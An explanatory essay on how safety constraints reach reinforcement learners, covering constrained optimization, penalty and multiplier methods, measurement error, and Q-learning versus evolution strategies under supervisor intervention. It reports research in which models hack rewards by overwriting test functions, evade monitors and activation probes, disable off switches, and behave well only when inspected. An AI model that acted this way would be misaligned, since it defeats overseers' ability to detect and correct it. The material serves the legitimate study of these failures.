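# Should a learning system see the shape of its own safety constraints?

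## What it means for a learning system to see a constraint

A safety constraint is a limit that a system must not break, whatever reward it could earn by doing so. Engineers who train a system by trial and error can build the constraint into the quantity that training maximizes, so that it affects every adjustment to the system. Or they can keep it out of that quantity and use it only to block bad actions or to inspect the finished system. Neither choice is obviously the one that produces the safer system.

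There are plausible arguments for and against giving a learning system information about its constraints. The argument for is that a learner cannot avoid what it has no information about. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, cite earlier control studies in which a learned controller, unaware of the filter that corrected its unsafe actions, kept attempting them, and the resulting overrides made the machine oscillate. The argument against is that information about a limit also shows the learner exactly where the limit lies and any flaw in how engineers measure it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model on coding tasks while a monitor, a second system that scores outputs for forbidden behaviour, penalized cheating.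 Monitors that passed more information into training suppressed more of the cheating, but the model also evaded them more often. Both arguments depend on conditions. For example, Oh and colleagues prove that a controller trained without knowing about its filter can do as well as the best safe one, provided that the filter intervenes only when it must and stays on after training.

### Policies, rewards and limits

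A delivery robot that runs on pavements might be required not to exceed 1 metre per second within 3 metres of a person. Its *policy* is the learned rule that maps what it observes (camera images, its own speed) to what it does (motor commands). In practice the policy is a neural network, a function with very many adjustable parameters. The *reward* is a number that scores behaviour; for this robot, it is higher the sooner the parcel arrives. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts, the environment returns a reward, and a training procedure called the *optimizer* changes the parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this loop with a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random and, over many episodes, learns to heat the room when it is cold. The optimizer usually follows a *gradient*,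 a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the objective changes when that parameter changes slightly.

Information can reach the optimizer without reaching the policy, and vice versa. The optimizer handles rewards and gradients during training, while the policy controls the robot and is all that remains when training ends. A robot may therefore slow down in crowds without ever receiving the speed limit of 1 metre per second, because training changed its parameters to produce slow commands. Another robot may receive that limit at every moment without acting on it, because no reward ever depended on it. An optimizer can also respond to a rule without observing it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, point out that an algorithm which never observes how a supervisor alters its actions still defines a mapping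 from the supervisor's rule to a policy. A different rule produces different experience, which may lead to a different policy.

The standard formal setting for a limit of this kind is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies the states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost for unwanted events and a threshold d. If R(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average and C(π) the total cost it incurs on average (both usually with later amounts discounted), the problem is:

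maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition for its benchmark, in which simulated robots earn reward for tasks such as reaching a goal or running fast. They incur costs for things like hitting obstacles or exceeding a speed limit.

The constraint limits only the average cost across trips. Suppose that each second of speeding has a cost of 1 and that d is 1 per trip. A robot that speeds for one second on every trip satisfies the constraint, and so does a robot that behaves perfectly on ninety-nine trips and speeds for a hundred seconds on the hundredth. Oh and colleagues object that this formulation permits rare catastrophes, and they instead require the probability of failure to be zero.

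Language models fit the same scheme. The model is the policy, the prompt is what it observes and the reply is what it does. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), as Lambert sets it out, developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of which replies are better and fit a *reward model* to them, a second network that scores new replies as people would probably have done. Finally the optimizer adjusts the language model to raise those scores. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the people, and too much optimization against it spoils the output: Lambert mentions repeated text, switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well and ends in a badly wrong answer. The usual restraint, which Lambert finds in most RLHF implementations as of 2026, is a penalty on the *KL divergence*. This quantity measures how far the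 new model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, generally the one that training started from, and it is zero when the two agree. The objective becomes:

maximize (average reward) − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. A fixed β penalizes drift but does not cap it. A Lagrangian penalty, whose weight rises while the model exceeds a limit and falls otherwise, is closer to a cap.

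### Five routes from a constraint to a learner

With *derivative exposure*, the optimizer receives the gradient of the constraint itself. Suppose the robot's developers have a simulator in which speed is a smooth function of the motor commands. The optimizer can then use the chain rule to find which way to adjust each parameter to lower the speed near people, and how fast the speed would change. The policy receives camera and speedometer readings but not the speed limit. One design in Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, works this way. Its last policy layer is a safety filter that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and gradients pass through the filter.

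*Score exposure* gives the optimizer a number without a slope. If the developers deduct two points from the reward for every metre per second above the limit, the scores show that one trip went worse than another, but not which parameter caused the difference. The policy gets no new information. The KL penalty can take either route. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that RLHF with the training algorithm PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas the later algorithm GRPO puts it directly into the loss, the function that the optimizer differentiates.

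Under *event exposure* the learner encounters only the consequence of a violation. For example, a governor limits the robot's motors to 1 metre per second whenever someone is near, but imposes no penalty. The optimizer receives ordinary rewards from trips on which a command for 2 metres per second produced no extra speed. The policy may well detect the intervention, because its speedometer reads 1 after a command for 2. Markgraf and colleagues compare their built-in filter with this kind of arrangement, placing the same filter outside the policy as part of the environment. Ending the episode at a violation is also event exposure, and so is the screening that Wong and colleagues tried, in which they dropped flagged outputs from the training data. Screening conveys very little, because the optimizer receives no penalty for a dropped output and does not learn from it.

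*Observation exposure* gives information about the constraint to the policy but not to the optimizer. The developers give the robot an extra input with the current speed limit, or with the seconds of speeding left in its budget. For a language model, they write the rule into the prompt. Unless some reward or consequence depends on speed near people, training does not push the robot to adjust its movement in response to the new input. Language models are a partial exception, because their earlier training on instructions already ties stated rules to behaviour.

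A *held-out check* plays no part in training. Inspectors drive the finished robot past dummies, measure its speed with radar, and scrap it if it fails. The optimizer gets no information from the check, and the policy gets none unless the dummies look different enough from people for the policy to respond to them differently.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) uses a simple numerical example to argue for holding a check back from training. Suppose that one training idea in ten produces an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of a hundred models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass. Developers who discard every failure and try another idea therefore end with an aligned model half the time, after five or six training runs on average.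 Now suppose that they penalize failure during training instead, and that a misaligned model needs only a tiny change of parameters to pass. Training will probably make that change. Every model would then pass, and the share of aligned ones would stay near 10%.

That last figure is an intuition about how training would go, as MacDermott concedes, and the dispute depends on it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* (2025), a reply, starts from Bayes' rule, by which the odds that a model is aligned after passing a test equal the prior odds multiplied by the test's power to discriminate. Training on the test weakens that power but may raise the prior odds. If a penalty applied early in training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, developers would be better off with those models even if the test became worthless. Keeping the test out of training is also a matter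 of degree, because developers who use each result to choose their next design are still optimizing against the test, only slowly.

### Constraints without a gradient

It is tempting to infer that a pass/fail limit is invisible to an optimizer that works by gradients. The inference fails because the optimizer does not need the slope of the constraint. It can use the slope of the policy's own probabilities, which is always available. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives the identity on which this rests, where x is an action drawn with probability p(x) and f(x) is its cost:

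slope of the average of f(x) = average of [ f(x) × slope of log p(x) ]

The method uses only the value of the cost f, so f can be a step function, a physical simulator or the output of a black box.

Suppose the robot chooses between "fast" and "slow" near a pedestrian, and a single parameter sets the probability p of "fast" through an S-shaped logistic curve. Each fast trip draws a fine of 1, and slow trips draw none. The average fine is therefore p, and its slope with respect to the parameter is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5. The optimizer can recover that slope from the fines alone. On each trip, it multiplies the fine by the slope of the log probability of the choice made. For a fast trip, that slope is 1 − p, so the product is 0.5. For a slow trip, the fine is zero, so the product is zero. Half the trips are fast, so the average is 0.25. Language-model developers routinely use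 this method when they train models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The learner loses precision. Each trip in the example yields either 0.5 or 0, never 0.25, and the noise grows quickly with the number of parameters and of things that affect the cost. The estimate also provides no information about behaviour the policy has not tried. A robot that never speeds near a child in training learns nothing about children from its fines, whereas a gradient taken from a model of its speed could provide some information.

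The derivative of a constraint does not always carry information about it, either. Shah and colleagues examine the simplest way to estimate the KL penalty from samples, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the reference model's probabilities for the text just generated. When developers put this estimate into the loss and differentiate it, the gradient averages zero, because probabilities must sum to one and any change that makes some replies more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The penalty then exerts no pull towards the reference model on average, and in their experiments training became unstable at several values of β. When developers instead put the same estimate into the reward, as a number that is not differentiated, the gradient is correct on average.

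These two properties need separate names. *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) calls a constraint nonquantifiable if the solver learns only whether it holds, and hidden if the problem statement does not mention it. Its example of a known but nonquantifiable constraint is a 100-watt limit on power use, where the simulator reports only whether use stayed under the limit. A simulation that crashes with an undocumented error code has violated a hidden constraint. On the robot, a warning light for "too fast" indicates a nonquantifiable constraint, and an unexplained shutdown indicates a hidden one. But even the shutdown shapes the policy if it makes the robot lose its reward.

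A model can also learn to evade a detector without receiving a gradient from it. In some runs, Wong and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the probe's output affected training only by lowering the reward. The model still learned to shift its activations so that the probe missed the cheating.

### Hugging a limit and gaming it

A robot is *boundary hugging* if it has learned to pass every pedestrian at exactly its limit of 1 metre per second because reward is highest there. If that speed is safe, this is the right solution to the problem its developers posed. One of Ji and colleagues' tasks is designed to have such a solution. It rewards a robot for following a circle that crosses forbidden ground, so the best permitted path runs along the boundary. Hugging becomes dangerous when something is uncertain. If the speedometer reads 5% low,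 a robot that holds a reading of 1 exceeds the limit every time it passes a pedestrian, while a reading of 0.9 would keep it within the limit. The usual remedy is to leave a margin like this, which makes deliveries slower.

*Constraint gaming* is a different failure, in which behaviour satisfies the measured constraint but violates the intended one. Suppose the limit applies only when the robot's camera detects a person, and the detector fails against low sun. A policy that takes the sunlit side of the street at full speed then has no measured violation. This can happen only if the measured constraint allows some behaviour that the intended one forbids. A learner may need only a pass/fail signal to find such behaviour, but if none exists, it cannot game the constraint even with access to every derivative.

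Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in how it is measured instead of by doing the task. It has the same structure as constraint gaming, but it exploits the measure of reward rather than the measure of cost. In the coding experiment of Wong and colleagues, the model did both. It hacked its reward by overwriting the function that tested its programs, and it gamed the constraint by learning to surround the overwritten function with explanations that a judging model tended to accept. When a policy's measured cost is just under the limit, an observer needs a second measurement, closer to what the developers meant, to tell whether the policy is hugging the constraint or gaming it.

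Several kinds of evidence bear on exposure, and each can settle only part of the question. Optimization theory can prove where a solution will lie relative to a limit, but it assumes the limit is exact, so it is relevant to hugging and hardly at all to gaming. Reinforcement learning theory can prove whether an algorithm responds to enforcement, but the results of Langlois and Everitt concern where learning ends up in finite worlds, which may be far from where a large network stops. Simulated control experiments can hold a constraint fixed and change only how it reaches the learner, as Markgraf and colleagues do, but a simulator usually measures speed and distance perfectly, which leaves little to game. Language-model training involves many imperfect measurements, but the experiments are often small. Wong and colleagues, for example, repeated each run ten times, with one model of four billion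 parameters and loopholes they already knew. Tests of finished models can vary what a policy observes, but they cannot alone show which training signal caused its response. Incidents show that a behaviour occurs outside experiments built to provoke it, but they lack a comparison run in which the constraint reached the system some other way.

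## Where each kind of constraint leaves the solution, in optimization theory

Suppose that the delivery robot has only one thing to decide, its speed x near people, in metres per second. A faster robot earns more until parcels begin to fall off, and its reward is

R(x) = 4x − x²

The reward peaks at 4 when x is 2. The limit is x ≤ 1, so the best permitted speed is 1, with a reward of 3. The policy in this problem is a single number and takes no input, so any difference between training methods must come from what the optimizer receives. The problem is also small enough that we can calculate by hand the speed each method produces.

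### When a limit binds

The usual starting point is the *Lagrangian*, which subtracts from the reward a multiple of the amount by which x exceeds the limit:

L(x, λ) = 4x − x² − λ(x − 1)

The weight λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe list four conditions that a solution must meet. The speed must respect the limit. The multiplier must be zero or positive, so the limit can only push the speed down. The multiplier must be zero unless the speed is exactly at the limit. The slope of L in x must be zero, which means that the upward pull of the reward and the downward push of the limit cancel. Because the reward here curves downwards throughout and there is room below the limit, any point that meets all four conditions is the optimum.

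Setting λ to 0 gives x = 2, which exceeds the limit of 1. So λ must be positive, x must be 1, and the slope condition 4 − 2x − λ = 0 gives λ = 2. If the limit were 3, then x = 2 with λ = 0 would meet every condition and the limit would make no difference. In a problem with a single peak, a limit *binds* only when the peak lies beyond it.

Boundary hugging therefore arises from the problem itself. Any method that solves this problem exactly leaves the robot at 1, whether or not it used the slope of the constraint. Binding limits are common in practice. On two simulated benchmarks in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the optimizer's answer lay on its visible limit, to within a millionth, 64% and 70% of the time.

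The multiplier is also the rate at which the best achievable reward changes with the limit. If the developers tighten the limit from 1 to 0.9, the best reward falls from 3 to 2.79, about twice the change in the limit. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) describes this rate as the slope of the curve that plots the best achievable reward against the limit. For the robot, that slope is 4 − 2d at a limit of d. It is 3 at a limit of 0.5 and only 0.2 at a limit of 1.9, so a weight that suits one limit may be far too high or too low for another on the same task.

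### Barriers and penalties

Developers who want to use an ordinary optimizer can include the limit in the reward. The table gives the speed that maximizes the combined objective for three common ways of doing this.

| Term added to the reward | Setting | Speed | Reward R(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier: μ ln(1 − x) | μ = 0.1 | 0.952 | 2.90 |
| | μ = 0.01 | 0.995 | 2.99 |
| Quadratic penalty: −(ρ/2)(x − 1)² above the limit | ρ = 10 | 1.167 | 3.31 |
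| | ρ = 100 | 1.020 | 3.04 |
| Linear penalty: −w(x − 1) above the limit | w = 1 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| | w = 2 or more | 1 | 3 |

A barrier keeps the robot short of the limit. Its push is μ divided by the remaining distance, so it grows without bound as x approaches 1. The robot settles where that push equals the slope of the reward, which is about 2 near the limit, so the gap is about μ/2. In general, the gap is about μ divided by the multiplier. Boyd and Vandenberghe also show that with one constraint the lost reward is at most μ. Their procedure solves the problem with a large μ, divides μ by 10 or 20, and solves again from the last answer, and every answer along the way is safe. The logarithm is undefined at or beyond the limit, so if the robot is already speeding, the developers must first find it a safe speed by some other means.

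*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the infinite slope by replacing the last stretch of the barrier with a straight line. When the parameter τ is 10, the logarithm applies until 0.01 short of the limit, the line has a slope of 10, and the robot still settles at 0.952. When τ is 1, the slope is only 1 and the robot settles at 1.5. The modified term works as a barrier only if the line's slope is at least as large as the multiplier, which developers seldom know in advance.

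The quadratic penalty errs in the other direction, letting the robot exceed the limit. The penalty's slope is zero at the limit, where the reward still has a slope of 2, so the robot speeds up until the two slopes match. The excess is 2/(2 + ρ), or roughly the multiplier divided by ρ. It shrinks as ρ grows but never reaches zero. Toussaint (2024) writes in *Augmented Lagrangian*, a set of lecture slides, that the method "will always lead to some violation". A very large ρ also requires smaller gradient steps. At ρ = 100, the objective curves fifty times as sharply above the limit as below it, and a gradient step longer than about 0.02 times the slope makes the speed oscillate more and more widely. Without the penalty, steps up to 1 times the slope are stable.

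A linear penalty has its full slope immediately beyond the limit. Once the weight w reaches 2, the penalty cancels the reward's slope at the limit, and the robot stops at exactly 1. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook on numerical optimization, gives the general result: under standard conditions, the true solution is a local optimum of the penalized problem whenever the weight exceeds the largest multiplier. However, the penalty has a kink at the limit, which methods that rely on smooth slopes handle badly.

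The penalty is exact only if it is zero below the limit. Developers often subtract w(x − 1) at every speed, which also rewards the robot for going slower than the limit. The robot's speed is then 1.5 when w = 1, 1 when w = 2 and 0.5 when w = 3. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object that a fixed weight like this sets the trade-off between reward and constraint, not the level of the constraint. In one of their examples, developers want at least half of a neural network's parameters to be zero, and they need seven full training runs to find a weight that comes within one percentage point of that target.

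Sometimes no penalty weight gives the solution to the constrained problem. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x at most some ε below 1. The solution is where sin x equals ε. But minimizing cos x + c sin x gives π/2 for every c below 1, which violates the constraint, and 0 for every c above 1, which satisfies it with more room than necessary. The combined objective bulges upwards in the middle, so its lowest point is always at an end of the interval. Neural network objectives may have such bulges too, and a developer who sees training jump from one extreme to the other as the weight changes may be seeing the effect of one.

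### Adjusting the multiplier during training

Developers can avoid guessing the weight by letting training find it. The optimizer alternates between two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(x − 1))

x ← x + α(4 − 2x − λ)

The first update raises and lowers the weight of a Lagrangian penalty. The second moves the speed along the slope of the Lagrangian. The constants η and α set the step sizes.

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, point out that the multiplier is a running total of past violations, so its value depends on the whole history of training. A long spell of speeding makes it large, and it stays large for a while after the speeding stops. For example, with η = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a robot that has already learned to drive at 2 with λ at 0 first drops below the limit on the tenth round. By then λ has reached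 2.7, well above the 2 needed to hold the robot at the limit, so the robot keeps slowing, to 0.81 on the fifteenth round. The multiplier then falls for too long, and around the thirtieth round the robot is back over the limit at about 1.03. The swings die out in this example. If the speed instead adjusts fully to each new λ and η is 4, the swings never die out, and the multiplier alternates between 0 and 4 while the robot alternates between 2 and a standstill.

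The remedy comes from control engineering. A *PI controller* responds to the current error as well as its running total, and here it adds a term to the multiplier update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(x − 1) + ω × (change in x since the last round))

When the speed is already falling, the extra term is negative and acts as a brake. With ω = 3, the robot in the example slows to 1 without dropping below it, but takes longer to get there. After ten rounds it is still at 1.35, while the robot without the brake is already under the limit. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that the braked update is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, an older method with well-understood guarantees. The combination avoids the permanent violation that a quadratic penalty leaves when used alone, because the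 multiplier supplies the push of 2 at the limit and the quadratic term need not supply any. It also finds the right answer to the cosine problem if the brake is strong enough.

Yang and colleagues criticize Lagrangian methods for imposing no penalty until a violation occurs. That is accurate at the start of training, when λ is usually zero. Once λ is positive, the term −λ(x − 1) has the same downward slope on both sides of the limit, which is why the robot above slowed to 0.81. The more serious weakness is that the method has to violate the limit to learn how large λ should be, unless someone supplies a good starting value. A barrier method can learn while staying within the limit. If the robot must respect the limit during training as well as afterward, this difference matters more than which solutions the two methods finally reach.

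### Withholding the slope

Now suppose that the optimizer can learn about the limit only from the fact that any trip faster than 1 metre per second receives zero reward. It must try different speeds to learn anything, so it picks a mean speed, and each trip's actual speed is drawn uniformly from within 0.1 metres per second of that mean.

Up to a mean of 0.9, no trip breaks the limit, and a higher mean earns more. At a mean of 0.95, a quarter of the trips break it and earn nothing, and the average reward drops from 2.79 to 2.13. The best mean is therefore 0.9. With noise of 0.01, the best mean is 0.99, and as the noise vanishes it approaches 1, the optimum a method with full access to the gradient would find. Withholding the gradient produces a margin, but its width depends on the exploration noise. A developer who reduces exploration late in training therefore also shrinks the margin, perhaps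 unintentionally.

The margin does not guarantee safety either. Bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is unbounded, so no mean is completely safe. With this noise, the best mean is about 0.82, and between 3% and 4% of trips still break the limit. The robot loses a finite amount of reward, about 3 units, when it forfeits a trip, so some risk of violation is worth taking.

The kind of constraint affects the path to the solution more than the solution itself. A learner that experiences only consequences has to break the limit to discover where it is, and it gets less evidence as it improves. If 1% of trips violate the limit, a batch of 100 trips contains no violations 37% of the time, and the optimizer then has no sign that the limit exists. Tangri and Calliess (2026) analyse this problem in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, for learners that must keep the probability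 of exceeding a cost limit below some threshold. When the permitted probability is small, as a safety engineer would want, estimates built from a pass/fail indicator become unstable.

The solution also depends on the kind of consequence. If a governor caps the speed but imposes no penalty, any mean command of 1.1 or more yields the full 3, so the objective does not favor a command of 1.1 over 2.

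### Selecting errors in the measurement

In all of these cases the training process used the robot's true speed. In practice, developers measure constraints with instruments, reward models and classifiers, which make mistakes. Suppose a policy runs the robot at a true speed of 1.2 when the limit is 1.0, and the developers measure that speed with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.2. The policy passes whenever the error is −0.2 or lower, which happens 16% of the time. If the developers test 100 such policies with independent errors, about 16 pass, and the chance that none does is roughly 3 in 100 million. Keeping the passing policy with the highest reward further favors violators, because the reward is 3.36 at a speed of 1.2 and 3 at the limit.

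*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls this effect the *optimizer's curse*, the name Smith and Winkler gave it in 2006. The option with the best estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too good, even if the estimates are right on average, because large favourable errors push options up the ranking. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias mathematically and relates it to overfitting, in which a model fits noise in its training data. Among 100 policies that all have a true cost of 1.2, the lowest reading will be about 0.7 on average, which looks comfortably safe.

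Selecting for favourable errors does not require a gradient. Developers do it by hand when they discard failing policies. An optimizer that receives the reading as a score reinforces whatever produces a low reading. An optimizer with the gradient of the reading moves directly towards lower readings, whether the true value has fallen or the error has grown. The gradient speeds up the search, and does so greatly when there are many parameters to adjust, but the search can find the errors under any form of exposure.

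How a learner can exploit a measurement error depends on whether the error persists. If a robot can take ten routes to the same address, and on one of them a sensor fault always makes its speed read 0.2 too low, it can drive that route at 1.2, register 1.0, and pass the speed check every time. Training will favour that route because it reliably earns more reward, and repeating the measurement gives the same error.

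Suppose instead that the error is fresh on every trip and averages zero on every route. Then no route has an advantage for training to reinforce. If a trip earns no reward when its reading is over the limit, the robot's best speed is about 0.75, so random error makes it more cautious. If the penalty is instead proportional to the reading, both above and below the limit, the errors average out and the best speed does not change. Fresh errors still mislead anyone who measures once and then chooses, but repeated measurements make this much less likely. A policy with a true cost of 1.2 passes three independent measurements only 0.4% of the time. The exception is a policy that can trigger repeated measurements itself and submit only the best one, which lets it exploit the random errors.

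Most learned constraints have lasting errors, since a trained network gives the same answer to the same input. Thind and colleagues study optimizers that use such a network in place of a slow simulator. The standard safeguard is to measure the network's error at random test points and add a margin large enough to cover the error at, say, 90% of them. In their experiments, a margin that covered about 90% of random points covered as few as 17% of the decisions the optimizer returned.

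They also prove that the shortfall has no limit, using a simple example. A decision is a pair of numbers u and v, each between 0 and 1, and the true constraint is u + v ≤ 1. The learned constraint omits u and requires only v ≤ 1, so its error equals u. A margin of 0.9 covers the error at 90% of random points and tightens the learned constraint to v ≤ 0.1. Suppose that every objective rewards a large v, and that some also reward a small u and others a large one. The optimizer returns either u = 0, v = 0.1, which satisfies the true constraint, or u = 1, v = 0.1, which violates it. The proportion of violations equals the proportion of objectives that favour a large u, which can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Raising the coverage to 99% does not change this proportion, because those objectives still lead the optimizer to u = 1, where the error is largest.

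### What a margin costs

Developers leave a margin for noise or measurement error by showing the optimizer a tighter limit than the real one. If the visible limit is 1 − m, the robot's best reward falls by 2m + m². A small margin therefore lowers the reward by about its width times the multiplier, and each equal increase in the margin lowers it by slightly more than the last. If the real limit does not bind, a small margin does not lower the reward.

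The necessary margin depends on the measurement error. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the developers want a policy just over the real limit to pass no more than once in a thousand tests, they need a margin of 0.62. A robot that meets the tightened limit of 0.38 earns 1.38, less than half of what the real limit allows. Even with this margin, if the developers test a hundred borderline policies, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least one passes. If the errors are independent between readings, averaging 25 readings cuts the standard deviation to 0.04 and the necessary margin to 0.12, which raises the reward to 2.74.

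Tangri and Calliess build the margin into the constraint itself. If a cost may exceed its limit with probability ε at most, their method requires

average cost + √(1/ε − 1) × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

This condition is smooth and has a usable slope, and any policy that truly meets it is safe whatever the shape of the cost distribution. For ε = 5% it requires a margin of 4.36 standard deviations, where a bell-shaped cost would need only 1.64. For the robot with even noise of 0.1, it sets the mean speed at 0.75 and the average reward at about 2.43, although a mean speed of 0.9 would never have broken the limit. Tangri and Calliess accept this loss deliberately, because a policy that meets the condition only through an estimation error may still satisfy the real limit.

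Lasting errors are harder to cover, because the margin must exceed the largest error the optimizer can reach, and random tests do not measure that. Thind and colleagues instead run the optimizer on a sample of objectives, check its decisions against the real simulator, and certify only margins under which violations are rare enough. Every certified margin they tested on new objectives kept violations below its target rate. Their method for correcting the learned constraint also produced no more violations than competing methods in 57 of 62 comparisons at equal cost. The simulator serves as a held-out check, and the developers use its results to set the visible limit. The guarantee covers a fixed optimizer and objectives of the same kind as those in the sample, so a learner that keeps training against the corrected limit needs new checks.

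## Whether a learner responds to enforcement it is never shown, in reinforcement learning theory

When the delivery robot made only one decision, commands of 1.1 and 2 received the same reward because the governor capped its speed without a penalty. But the governor can change which route receives the most reward when the robot makes many decisions in a row. Whether training responds to the governor depends on the learning algorithm and on whether the developers record the action the policy chose or the action the robot carried out.

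### When the executed action is not the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt extend the Markov decision process to cover this case. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds an action-selection function:

P_A(a | π, s) = probability that the robot carries out action a in state s when its policy is π

Without enforcement, this function is the policy's own probability of choosing a. If a governor forbids "fast" near people, the function sets the probability of "fast" to zero and rescales the rest, so a policy that chooses "fast" 60% of the time always drives slowly there. The function depends on the whole policy, not only on the chosen action, so it can also describe a supervisor who first runs the policy in a simulator, or who reads a network's internal activations and lets the network proceed only if they make sense.

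A learner that loses reward when someone modifies its actions can recover the loss by steering toward states where enforcement is weaker, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt say that an algorithm which prefers such policies has an *adversarial state incentive*. The learner can also adjust its policy so that it doesn't trigger the enforcement, which they call an *adversarial policy incentive*. This second behaviour may be harmless. Developers want a robot to learn to command 1 metre per second because the governor doesn't change such commands, but they don't want a network to learn activations that look sensible to an inspector while it does something else.

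### What the update rule leaves out

Suppose the robot starts each trip at a depot. It can take a footpath, which earns 0.9 and brings it back to the depot, or turn into a crowded street, which earns 1. In the street it can drive fast, which earns another 1, or slowly, which earns 0, and either way it returns to the depot. A supervisor watches the street and overrides "fast" nearly every time, but does not watch the footpath. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward.

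Without the supervisor, the street is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 and the footpath is worth 1.8. With the supervisor, every second reward on the street route disappears, so its value falls to about 1.33 and the footpath becomes the better choice.

*Evolution strategies* respond to enforcement without observing the supervisor. They try slightly different policies, add up the total reward of each, and move toward those that earned more. Langlois and Everitt prove that the solution for any method that directly maximizes total reward is the best policy for the environment with enforcement included. Such a method has both adversarial incentives.

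*Q-learning* gives a different result. It keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each state, and moves each estimate toward

reward + γ × (highest estimate among the actions available next)

where γ is the discount, here 0.5. In the street the highest estimate belongs to "fast", which is worth 2, so the estimate for turning into the street is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The supervisor's habit of overriding "fast" does not enter the calculation. The robot keeps turning into the street, keeps choosing "fast", and keeps earning 1.33. Langlois and Everitt prove the general result. The equation that Q-learning solves, known as the Bellman optimality equation, does not contain the action-selection function, so its solution is the policy that would be best with no enforcement.

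*Sarsa* replaces the highest estimate with the estimate for one particular next action. In an ordinary environment, the agent executes the action its policy chose. Under enforcement the two can differ, so the developers have to pick which one to use. If they use an action drawn from the policy (*virtual Sarsa*), the result is the same as for Q-learning. If they use the executed action (*empirical Sarsa*), the next action in the street is nearly always "slow", so the estimate for turning into the street falls to about 1.45 and the robot takes the footpath. But if it is in the street, it still chooses "fast", because it estimates that action's value as if the action will be executed. Empirical Sarsa thus has the adversarial state incentive but not the adversarial policy incentive. In some environments its equations have no solution, so it cannot converge.

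The convergence proofs for Q-learning require the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who always blocked "fast" would leave the agent with no evidence of what "fast" is worth.

### The gridworld experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions on a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. The table gives each algorithm's behaviour, which was the same in all 100 of its training runs, and average rewards calculated from the rules of the task. The last two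 columns come from two gridworlds that Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. In one, a supervisor may halt the agent for good unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes 90% of the agent's later actions random.

| Algorithm | Preferred setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
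|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

An honest policy, which completes the task in both settings, would average 1.8. Q-learning began close to that policy because of the order in which the program broke ties, but training moved it to one that earned far less. Evolution strategies needed orders of magnitude more data, but they found a policy that behaves well under inspection and exploits the flaw otherwise. Langlois and Everitt write that Q-learning is arguably the safer choice here, since its attempts to exploit the flaw are obvious to the supervisor.

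The deceptive policy also depends on observing whether the agent is in the simulation or in reality. If the two looked identical, the policy would have to exploit with the same probability p in both, and its average reward in reality would be 2 − 4p − p². That is highest when p is zero, so honest work would be the best policy even for a direct reward maximizer. The optimizer would still receive the same kind of signal, and only the policy's inputs would have changed.

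The whisky result shows that ignoring modifications can lead to the wrong behaviour. Q-learning drinks the whisky for the same reason it leaves the off switch alone, which is that its update omits whatever happens between choice and execution. Developers can get the right behaviour in both worlds by recording the action the policy chose in the whisky world and the action the agent executed in the off-switch world. Recording the chosen action makes the interference part of the environment, so Q-learning learns about it as it does the rest of the environment. This works only if the interference depends on the current state and choice, not on how the policy would behave elsewhere.

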